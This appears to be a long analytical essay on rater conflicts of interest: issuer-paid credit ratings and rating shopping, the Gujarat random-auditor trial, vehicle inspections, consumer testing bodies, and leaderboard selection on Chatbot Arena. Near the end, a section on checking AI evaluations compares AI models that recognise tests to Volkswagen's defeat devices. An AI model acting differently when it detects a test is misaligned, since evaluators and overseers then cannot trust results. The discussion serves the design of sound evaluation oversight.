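The change in the 1970s provides an unusually clean test of whether ratings depend on who pays. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged corporate issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both often rated the same bond. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared both agencies' ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

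Because Moody's was rating the same bonds, a change in the economy or in borrowers' quality can't easily explain the result. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would gain most from being generous. That pattern counts against the explanation that S&P became more generous because issuers were now giving it reassuring private information. The study is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but it does not establish which agency's grades were more accurate. The shift it found in corporate ratings was also modest, far smaller than the collapse of 2007.

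*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs, the kind of product that did collapse. It compares the share of each CDO that a leading agency rated AAA with the share the agency's main model would have allowed. The agency often departed from the model's figure, usually in the issuer's favour, and it added the most to the AAA share of deals that looked worst in the model. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA.

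The deals that got the most help from the adjustments later suffered worse downgrades than the others. Departing from a model can be good judgment, since analysts may know something that the model leaves out, but in that case these deals should have done as well as the others. The downgrades strongly suggest that the adjustments were mistakes. They don't show that the agency made them for money, since it could have been too optimistic for other reasons.

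*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) examined whether agencies favoured their biggest customers by comparing mortgage-backed securities that large and small issuers sold between 2000 and 2006. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar ones with the same rating from small issuers. The large issuers' securities from those years also later lost more of their value.

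That is what one would expect if agencies were more lenient with clients who brought them more business. But large issuers may also have differed from small ones in ways the ratings didn't capture, so this evidence is less direct than the comparison of S&P and Moody's. It also shows that some investors suspected the ratings at the time but still bought the bonds, charging extra for the risk.

### The case for the agencies

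Issuers had been paying for corporate ratings since the early 1970s, and those ratings never failed on anything like this scale. The agencies made embarrassing mistakes, such as rating Enron investment grade until days before its bankruptcy, but over the long run fewer than 1% of AAA corporate bonds have defaulted within ten years. This suggests that payment by issuers is not enough on its own to make ratings unreliable.

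Agencies had less reason to cheat when they rated corporate bonds than when they rated mortgage deals, and their mistakes were easier to see. No single company supplied much of an agency's income, investors could read the company's accounts, and the agencies had decades of defaults to learn from. A bank arranging mortgage deals, however, brought repeat business and could adjust the layers of a deal until they just met the standard for AAA. This difference fits Mathis and colleagues' argument about agencies that depend on income from rating complex products.

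The agencies could also have been sincerely wrong. Their data came largely from years of rising house prices and included few of the riskier loans that lenders had begun to offer. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the largest losses because they had kept the supposedly safest CDO layers. Bankers who knew the ratings were worthless would be unlikely to have kept them, although those who earned bonuses on the deals did not always bear the losses.

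Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model partly on the ground that even the mortgage ratings contained useful information. Mandel combined figures from Moody's and S&P for securities they had rated in 2006:

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
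| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Securities with better grades did default less often, as Mandel says. But investors and the regulators who set capital rules needed to know how risky the securities were, as well as which were riskier. S&P describes an AAA bond as one that could survive a downturn like the Great Depression, yet about a fifth of the prime securities failed in a milder downturn.

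A default or a downgrade does not mean investors lost everything. In NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig estimated that losses on privately issued mortgage-backed securities through 2013 came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. AAA subprime securities did fairly well compared with other parts of the market. These findings are a serious objection to using the share of downgraded securities as a measure of the damage. They apply less to CDOs, where the raters' error about how likely defaults were to happen together did the most harm.

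*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the idea that payment was to blame. Banks almost stopped issuing subprime securities after mid-2007, so S&P had practically no new subprime fees to win. If fees had been the only problem, its ratings should then have become accurate.

In April 2008 analysts at UBS, including Lucas, predicted losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of subprime indexes. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July the analysts predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade at the time of the prediction. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge the bonds.

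The end of subprime fees did not remove every motive for high ratings, which weakens an otherwise impressive comparison. Harsh downgrades would have hurt the banks that held these securities, and those banks still bought other ratings from S&P. S&P also admitted an error with each downgrade, at a time when investors were looking for someone to sue.

Lucas also faults the payment model. He argues that issuer fees and regulatory demand let S&P make money for decades without being particularly good at credit analysis, until it could no longer do it. If he is right, removing the fees would take away a reason to inflate ratings but would not restore the lost skill. He would therefore make agencies earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who have little reason to pay for bad analysis.

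## Rating shopping and the attempts to end it

An issuer usually both chooses and pays its rating agency, so people can easily blame the payment for harm that comes from the choice. A paid agency may shade its opinion to keep a client. But even if every agency is honest, an issuer that can collect several opinions and publish only the best will end up with a flattering one. Paying agencies from a neutral fund would remove their reason to please the issuer, but the issuer could still pick the most favorable opinion.

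### How honest ratings produce a biased one

Suppose two agencies estimate the quality of the same bond. Each is right on average, but each estimate contains an independent random error. The higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is unbiased, so the higher estimate is too high by half the gap, on average. If both errors follow the same bell curve, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, and the higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. With three agencies, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

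The effect on a single grade can be larger. Say a bond doesn't deserve AAA, but each honest agency has a 20% chance of giving it AAA by mistake:

| Opinions the issuer collects | Average error of the highest, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one mistaken AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 89% |

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without a collapse like that of 2007. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that shopping had become more harmful because securities had become more complex. Honest agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several. If their errors on an ordinary corporate bond have a standard deviation of half a notch (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-), the best of three ratings is too high by 0.4 notches on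 average. That rises to 1.7 notches for a complicated mortgage deal if the standard deviation is two notches.

Rating shopping takes advantage only of errors that differ between agencies. If all three agencies rely on the same mistaken house-price forecast, all three ratings are wrong, but the issuer gains nothing from that error by choosing between them.

A reader who knows that the issuer asked three agencies can subtract the 0.85. But before the 2010 reforms, an underwriter (the bank arranging a deal) could pay a small fee to break the contract and hide a rating it disliked, according to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013). And a capital rule that treats every AAA bond alike makes no adjustment, however well investors understand the problem.

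### How much shopping there was

If issuers shop for ratings, the evidence should appear among securities with only one rating, because some of their issuers will have tried other agencies and failed to get the rating they wanted. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for this evidence by comparing the first ratings of about 28,000 layers of structured deals with their ratings in January 2008.

Among layers of the same type and year, those with a single rater were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more than one. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, since agencies had downgraded 13% of layers with one rater, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three, but complicated deals tended to have more raters. For layers that started at AAA, the estimated gap was 14 points in one version of the test and 8 points in another, and the 8-point result could easily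 have been due to chance.

Of the layers with only one rating, 70% were rated by S&P. Its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt treated defaults in different industries as unrelated, which let issuers reach a target grade with a thinner junior layer. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put layers from 18 deals on watch, including 14 deals that no other agency had rated.

This looks like shopping, but shopping can't explain much of the collapse, because only 6% of the layers had a single rating. Griffin and colleagues' results for 2,790 CDOs are even harder to reconcile with the shopping theory. Layers rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P later defaulted more often than layers with an AAA from only one of the two. Investors had accepted lower yields on the layers with both ratings, presumably because two opinions seemed safer than one.

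Their explanation is "catering", in which an agency changes its opinion because the issuer could go elsewhere. They obtained both agencies' model inputs for 716 CDOs. For the same deal, the two agencies' estimates differed by an average of 57% for default correlation and 30% for default probability. Yet in the wider set of deals rated by both agencies, 96% of the money rated AAA had that rating from both.

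The agencies closed the gap by departing from their models. Where Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA layer 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7% above its own model's figure. In the opposite case, Moody's went 3.5% above its own. As in Griffin and Tang's earlier study, the adjustments predicted later downgrades. The agency that had first thought a deal's collateral riskier later downgraded the deal more than the other did, as if returning to that view.

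Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. An agency that expects to be replaced will tend to give in before the banker leaves, so shopping can do a lot of harm while producing very few single-rated deals for researchers to count.

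### More agencies, worse ratings?

After 2008, many politicians hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea on corporate bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using the growth of Fitch. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where Fitch gained a lot and where it gained little.

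Ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-notch rise for roughly one firm in five, or one in nine after controlling for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, firms with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

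Shopping in the strict sense can't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate practically every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer therefore can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits each agency stood to lose by being lax. Strausz's model of certifiers has the same mechanism, with splitting the market halving the value of a good reputation.

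Becker and Milbourn's finding that rating quality fell as Fitch grew is contested, because Fitch may have grown in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. They tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, and still found lower quality. But Bae, Kang and Wang controlled differently for unobserved industry effects in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

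The evidence from other markets is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that insurance companies' ratings improved when a second agency entered the market. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. We therefore can't conclude that competition always corrupts raters, but there is little evidence that it reliably improves them, at least where the rated firm chooses its rater.

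### Showing the file to rival agencies

The first American remedy let issuers keep choosing their rating agency but was meant to open that choice to scrutiny. In 2009 the SEC extended its Rule 17g-5 to structured products. The rule requires an issuer to put the information it gives its chosen agency on a website that other recognized agencies can open. A rival can then publish an unsolicited rating, so an agency that inflates a grade risks being contradicted within weeks instead of years.

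The SEC's system for encouraging unsolicited ratings is weak because nobody pays for them. To contradict a rating, a rival agency has to do the same analysis for free, and it may annoy a bank whose next deal it hopes to rate. *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* records that agencies did start to publish unsolicited commentary on each other's ratings. Commentary costs less to produce than a rating, but a bank can ignore it because capital rules depend on the rating. In 2013 the SEC was still holding a panel on how well its system encouraged unsolicited ratings. Lucas judges the new agency rules of 2006 to 2010 a failure overall and argues that one of them made rating shopping worse.

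### Assigning the agency

Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, that would have created an independent board to pick the rating agency for each structured product instead of the issuer. Manns (2013) explains in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* that the board would have started with a lottery or something like it and later moved towards rewarding good performance.

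Under random assignment, the issuer could still have paid the agency. Manns notes that the proposals to replace the existing system mostly treat the issuer's choice of agency, not its payment, as the source of the conflict of interest. The arithmetic supports them, because the issuer can't discard the opinion of an agency drawn by lot, so an honest agency's ratings are right on average. A dishonest agency also gains much less by flattering an issuer that can't choose to hire it again. Researchers in Gujarat were already testing random assignment of pollution auditors, but it had not been put into practice for bond ratings.

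The rating agencies opposed the amendment, and Congress weakened it. Section 939F of the final law required the SEC to study the matter and then set up the assignment system, unless it "determines an alternative system would better serve the public interest" (quoted in Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*). Manns points out that this left the SEC free to do almost anything. The SEC was also so short of money that it struggled to fund a 20-person office to oversee raters.

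The SEC published its report in December 2012, more than two years after the law passed. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5, and other ways of paying rating agencies. It chose none of these and recommended a roundtable, which took place in May 2013, but no assignment board followed.

Besides politics, the plan faced the obstacle that accuracy is very hard to measure. An agency with guaranteed work has little reason to do it well, so the board would eventually have to reward accurate ratings. Suppose a careful agency's top-rated bonds each have a 1% chance of default over some period, and a careless agency's have a 2% chance. After 100 bonds each, there is still about a 40% chance that the careless agency will have no more defaults than the careful one, even if defaults are independent. Manns adds that agencies would learn to tailor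 their ratings to whatever measure the board used, and might copy each other to avoid standing out. Assigning work by lottery avoids this problem but doesn't reward quality.

### Letting investors pay

A few agencies never stopped charging investors, and the evidence on their work is favourable. Griffin and colleagues cite Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), who found that ratings paid for by issuers were less accurate and less timely than those paid for by investors. They also cite Xia's research on Egan-Jones, a small American agency then funded by subscriptions. Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for firms that outsiders found hard to judge.

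Fitch and Egan-Jones both competed with S&P, but only Fitch competed for the same issuers' fees. Egan-Jones could publish an unwelcome opinion about a firm that had never hired it, so it made S&P's mistakes easier to notice without giving issuers another agency to turn to for a favorable rating. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differ in many other respects, but it fits the theory of reputational discipline, in which an agency's honesty depends heavily on how likely its dishonesty is to be detected.

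Investors have conflicts of interest too, though. Manns expects an investor-owned agency to be tempted to inflate the ratings of assets its owners hold and understate the ratings of assets they plan to buy. The investors best able to run an agency are also the least willing to share what they know, because they profit from knowing it first. Ratings sold by subscription are also still easy to copy, and investors bound by ratings rules may welcome generous grades.

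Egan-Jones did not stay a pure subscription business either. It took on work for paying issuers, and in 2022 it paid the SEC a $1.7 million penalty to settle conflict-of-interest charges, including that it had rated a client that supplied at least 10% of its revenue.

### Rotation in Europe

The European Union tried limiting how long an issuer could keep the same agency. An agency that will lose a client anyway has less to gain by pleasing it, and it knows that a successor will look at its work. The European Commission first wanted rotation across most of the market, but the rule that passed in 2013 covered only re-securitizations, which are bonds made from layers of other deals, like the CDOs that failed in 2007. Issuers of these had to switch agencies for new deals after four years. The EU then banned most new re-securitizations from 2019, so the rule has rarely applied and offers almost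 no evidence about whether rotation works.

Rotation also lets the issuer choose the next agency. The same law's requirement that every structured product have two ratings does more to reduce shopping. In the earlier example, where each of three agencies has a 20% chance of a mistaken AAA, an issuer that needs only one AAA gets it 49% of the time. If it needs two, the chance falls to 10%. This benefit shrinks as the number of agencies grows, and disappears if they all cater to issuers.

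### Taking ratings out of the rules

Another approach is to make a high rating less valuable. Section 939A of Dodd-Frank ordered every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its regulations and substitute another standard of creditworthiness, according to UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*. This was the most fully implemented of the American remedies. Lucas reports that solvency rules for banks and insurers now use ratings less than before, or not at all.

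But Section 939A binds only federal agencies, and the states regulate US insurers. State regulators still use ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against many of its bonds. That gap matters more now that insurers hold large amounts of private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make outside banks and public bond markets. Many of these loans have a "private letter" rating, which only the borrower and its lenders can see.

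Nearly everything that limits rating shopping is missing from this market, where ratings are private. Rival agencies can't contradict a rating they never see, and the public can't count an agency's mistakes. The insurer reads the rating but also wants it to be high, because a better grade lets it hold less capital. Some insurers also belong to the same group as the fund that arranged the loan.

In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the bank UBS, warned that insurers were shopping for ratings among small agencies, much as banks had before 2008. The state regulators' analysts had compared private ratings with their own judgments of the same securities and found the private ratings almost three notches higher on average. The regulators' association later removed the analysts' report from its website. The comparison doesn't show who was right, since the analysts could have been too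 strict and few of these loans have been through a recession. The association approved a procedure, starting in January 2026, that lets its analysts challenge a rating that looks at least three notches too high. The borrower and its lenders still choose the agency, but analysts with no stake in the grade can also review the rating letter.

### Many private entries on an AI leaderboard

Selective publication can happen even when ratings are free and there is only one rater. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed AI models. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. Some developers could enter unreleased variants under code names, see how they scored and decide which to release. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it launched its Llama 4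 models in April 2025.

If 27 variants were equally good and differed only by luck in the voting, the highest score would be about 2 standard deviations too high. The operator, LMArena, replied that developers couldn't simply publish their luckiest test, because the site lists only models the developer has released. It also said that any developer could submit variants, and that choosing the best of several real models is not cheating.

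Both sides have a point, and we can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much of the best variant's lead is real and how much is luck. Suppose the variants' true appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 22 points above the average variant, of which about 18 are real and 4 or 5 are luck. The luck stays in the ranking if the site keeps the votes from the private test, but not if it scores the released model only on fresh votes.

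The 18 real points measure only how much the site's voters like a model. A developer that tests 27 variants, unlike one that tests a single variant, can pick the one those voters like best, even if it is no better at anything else. In an extreme case, the Llama 4 model with which Meta reached second place was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its rules on reproducible results a few weeks before the paper appeared.

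Singh and colleagues wanted to bar developers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on how many private variants each could test. A limit of three would cut the part of a developer's best score that is due to luck from 2 standard deviations to 0.85. Publishing every score would let readers correct for luck themselves, which they could never do for the ratings that underwriters paid to hide.

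## Assigned auditors, pooled fees and re-measurement: the Gujarat experiment

The American plan to assign rating agencies to bond issuers went no further than a roundtable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator randomly assigned auditors to factories, then checked whether the auditors told the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

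### How the audits worked before

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Gujarat's safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that filed no report. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, a rotation rule like the one Europe later tried for bond ratings.

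But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), while plants paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from these prices that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the requirement scrapped because nobody acted on the results, but they lost.

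### Readings just under the limit

The researchers used back-checks, which are independent repeat measurements, to find out how false the reports were. Staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

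Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. The easiest choice for an auditor who hadn't taken a measurement was to write down a number slightly below the limit, which made the plant compliant without drawing attention.

Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. This may account for some of the gap between the two sets of readings. But emissions vary too much for so many plants to land just under the limit on purpose, and running cleaner during visits wouldn't explain how auditors could charge less than the cost of measuring.

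### The four changes

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 moved to a new system and 240 stayed with the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A plant could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, so auditors had much less to gain from a reputation for leniency.

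The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money the researchers had raised. The fee covered the average cost of a proper audit plus a small profit, and it didn't depend on what the auditor found.

The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew what share of readings the colleges would repeat, but not which ones.

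Checking one reading in five deters fabrication more than a 20% rate might seem to. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that the colleges check at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The back-checks carried no stated penalty in the first year, but in the second the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000 rupees while paying the most accurate auditors 50% more than the least accurate.

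### What happened to the reports and the pollution

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some misreporting continued under the new system, though. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old. Firms reported truthfully when it was profitable, but still gave plants falsely favorable readings under the old system. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms or from extra income making firms more honest in general.

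About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance.

This result is less certain than the one about honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

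Honest reports reduced pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Plants at less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

### Which of the changes mattered

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately.

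Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money or share it with the plant. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, since a lenient auditor will keep getting hired. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

There is some evidence that two parts of the new system helped: pay for accuracy and checks on auditors' work. When pay for accuracy began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate in plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. But the researchers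 didn't randomise either comparison, so other explanations are possible.

Vehicle inspections in New York State help show why a fixed fee isn't enough if customers can still choose their inspector. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations. A station couldn't compete for drivers by cutting the price of a test, but it could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. A loyal customer might then bring in repair work worth far more than the test.

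Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New stations, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

The study wasn't an experiment, and areas with many stations could differ in other ways. But Bennett and colleagues found that differences between vehicles were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Competition also had a larger effect on the tests that were easiest to manipulate. A mechanic testing an older car, for example, could substitute a cleaner one. The study is better evidence that competition can corrupt a rater than the disputed findings about Fitch, because its data cover thousands of local markets instead of a few dozen industries.

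Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of vehicle test results dropped suddenly at the legal limit, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### What the trial leaves open

About 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that. Some were exempt or had closed, but others risked skipping the audit, so better auditors couldn't report on them. The dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip it under the old system.

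The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### From trial to policy

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that included random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence them. Plants pay the fixed fee themselves, which suggests that the regulator cared more about who chose the auditor and set the price than about who paid.

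Gujarat has kept assigning auditors at random, and Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) includes an order to do so for 2020–21. But J-PAL and 3ie give no new figures on how accurate audit reports have been since the scheme went statewide, so the trial remains the main evidence that it works.

India's national government issued audit rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for letting a government official's report override the auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. The override could protect the public from a bad auditor, but officials could also use it to favour a plant with connections in government. Without published audits, outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

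### What a second team could check in AI

A smokestack is easy to measure again, and a saved AI model is in some ways even easier because it doesn't change from day to day. For a second team to run the same test, the developer would have to preserve the exact version the evaluator tested, along with its instructions, tools and safeguards.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answered 30% of 500 dangerous questions correctly, and a second team gets 45%. If the answers are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at most 3.2 percentage points due to chance. A 15-point gap is almost certainly not luck, so either one team made a mistake or lied, or the teams ran the test differently.

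There are far fewer AI developers than Gujarat factories, so an evaluator writes fewer reports to check. If it writes three dishonest reports and a second team checks a random 20% of all reports, the chance of catching at least one is only 49%. It would be better for the second team to repeat a fifth of the tests in every report. That team would need nearly the same access as the first, and developers may be reluctant to grant that twice.

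Auditors in Gujarat reported numbers that anyone with the right equipment could check. Back-checks work less well when the evaluator's job is to search for flaws. If the evaluator reports a way around a model's safeguards, a second team can follow the same steps and see whether they work. But an evaluator that wants to please a developer will report that it found nothing serious. A second team would have to repeat the whole search to test that claim, and even if it found a flaw, the first team might have been honest but unlucky.

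One solution is to plant flaws, as in a theoretical proposal by Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Someone could similarly hide known weaknesses in a model before an evaluator examines it. An evaluator that missed most of them would have trouble defending its clean reports.

Repeating a test can also reproduce its errors. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when a test was probably under way and changed how the car behaved. An honest second laboratory running the same test would have got the same misleading result. AI models that recognise tests create the same problem, so some checks would have to use different tests or examine the model's behaviour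 in ordinary use.

Judgments about a company's practices are the hardest to back-check. A second team can inspect a random sample of records to verify some of the underlying facts, such as who had access to a model or whether staff reported an incident on time. It can also read the same safety report and say whether it agrees with the conclusion. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company manages its risks well, and no instrument can settle which of them is right. Paying evaluators to agree with the second team would encourage them to guess the conventional answer.

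Some proposals for AI include random assignment and pooled fees. These would stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with more work, even where back-checks are impossible. But evaluators would still be guaranteed work, a problem the American plan for rating agencies also faced. Changing evaluators every year would waste much of the time they spend learning a developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

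Gujarat could impose these rules because the law required the audits and the regulator could close a plant that refused one, but an AI developer that volunteers for an evaluation can turn down an evaluator it doesn't like.

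## Payment by readers and the state: Consumer Reports, Which? and Stiftung Warentest

Consumer organizations buy the products they test in shops, as any customer would, so a manufacturer can't turn down one it doesn't like. Consumer Reports has worked this way in the United States since 1936, Which? in Britain since 1957 and Stiftung Warentest in Germany since 1964. All three refuse manufacturers' advertisements and get most of their income from readers who pay for the results.

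### From the shop to the score

Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023) describes the German procedure. Staff choose a subject, partly from readers' suggestions, survey what is on sale and buy the products at retail. They draft a test programme, discuss it with a panel of experts and send the final version to the manufacturers. An independent laboratory then runs the tests.

Before turning measurements into grades, from "very good" to "poor", the foundation tells each manufacturer what the laboratory measured. A manufacturer can therefore dispute a measurement, but it has no grade to bargain over yet. Staff verify the article before it goes to print.

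Consumer Reports does more of the work itself, in its own laboratories and on its own car track. It buys the cars it tests, and its *Financials* lists $2.9 million worth of them among its assets. Which? tested 3,390 products in the year to June 2025 and accepts no free samples from manufacturers or retailers. When Which? investigates a company, it usually prints the company's reply.

Buying anonymously stops a manufacturer from sending a specially prepared sample, but the sample can still be too small to reveal occasional faults. If 10% of a model's units are faulty, a tester who buys three has only a 27% chance of getting a faulty one. Laboratory tests are therefore much better at finding bad designs than occasional bad units. Consumer Reports partly makes up for this by asking its members what has broken.

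The tester also has to decide how much each measurement counts. Suppose one lawnmower gets 1.5 for cutting and 3.5 for durability on the German scale, where 1 is best, and another gets 2.5 and 2.0. If cutting counts for 70% of the grade, the first mower wins by 2.1 to 2.35. If the two count equally, the second wins by 2.25 to 2.5 with the same measurements. Sending out the programme before the tests helps because the tester can't then quietly pick the criteria that suit a favourite.

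Some failures override the average. In 2023 the foundation graded two Maxi-Cosi child seats "poor" overall because it had found a suspected carcinogen in a label. During a durability test that year, a mower caught fire and destroyed the test rig and several other mowers, so the foundation published the report on time without any durability grades.

### Where the money comes from

| Income | Consumer Reports, year to May 2025 | Which?, year to June 2025 | Stiftung Warentest, 2023 |
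|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to readers | $208.3m, including other sales | about £60m | €50.2m |
| Donations and grants | $36.1m | £0.03m | none listed |
| Annual state grant | none listed | none listed | €0.5m |
| Seals, commissions and other business | not listed separately | £21m | €5.7m, all from seals |
| Investments | $32.0m | £1.3m | €6.9m |

Readers supply more than 70% of income at Which?, nearly 80% at Stiftung Warentest and at most about 75% at Consumer Reports. The exact figure for Consumer Reports is unclear because its summary accounts put subscriptions, newsstand sales and "other sales" on one line. Those accounts don't show how much it earns from commissions, even though it asks others to be open.

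Consumer Reports is a nonprofit whose members elect its board. Which? is a charity, the Consumers' Association, that owns a trading company, Which? Limited. The company sells subscriptions and endorsements and passes its profits to the charity, which campaigns and does research. According to the Charity Commission's *Consumers' Association*, trading brought in £81.5 million of the £83.7 million total income, so the charity could hardly survive without the company. The charity and the company have separate boards and chairs, but the *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers' Association* (2025) lists revenue and profit among the group's four measures of success, alongside consumer impact and staff engagement.

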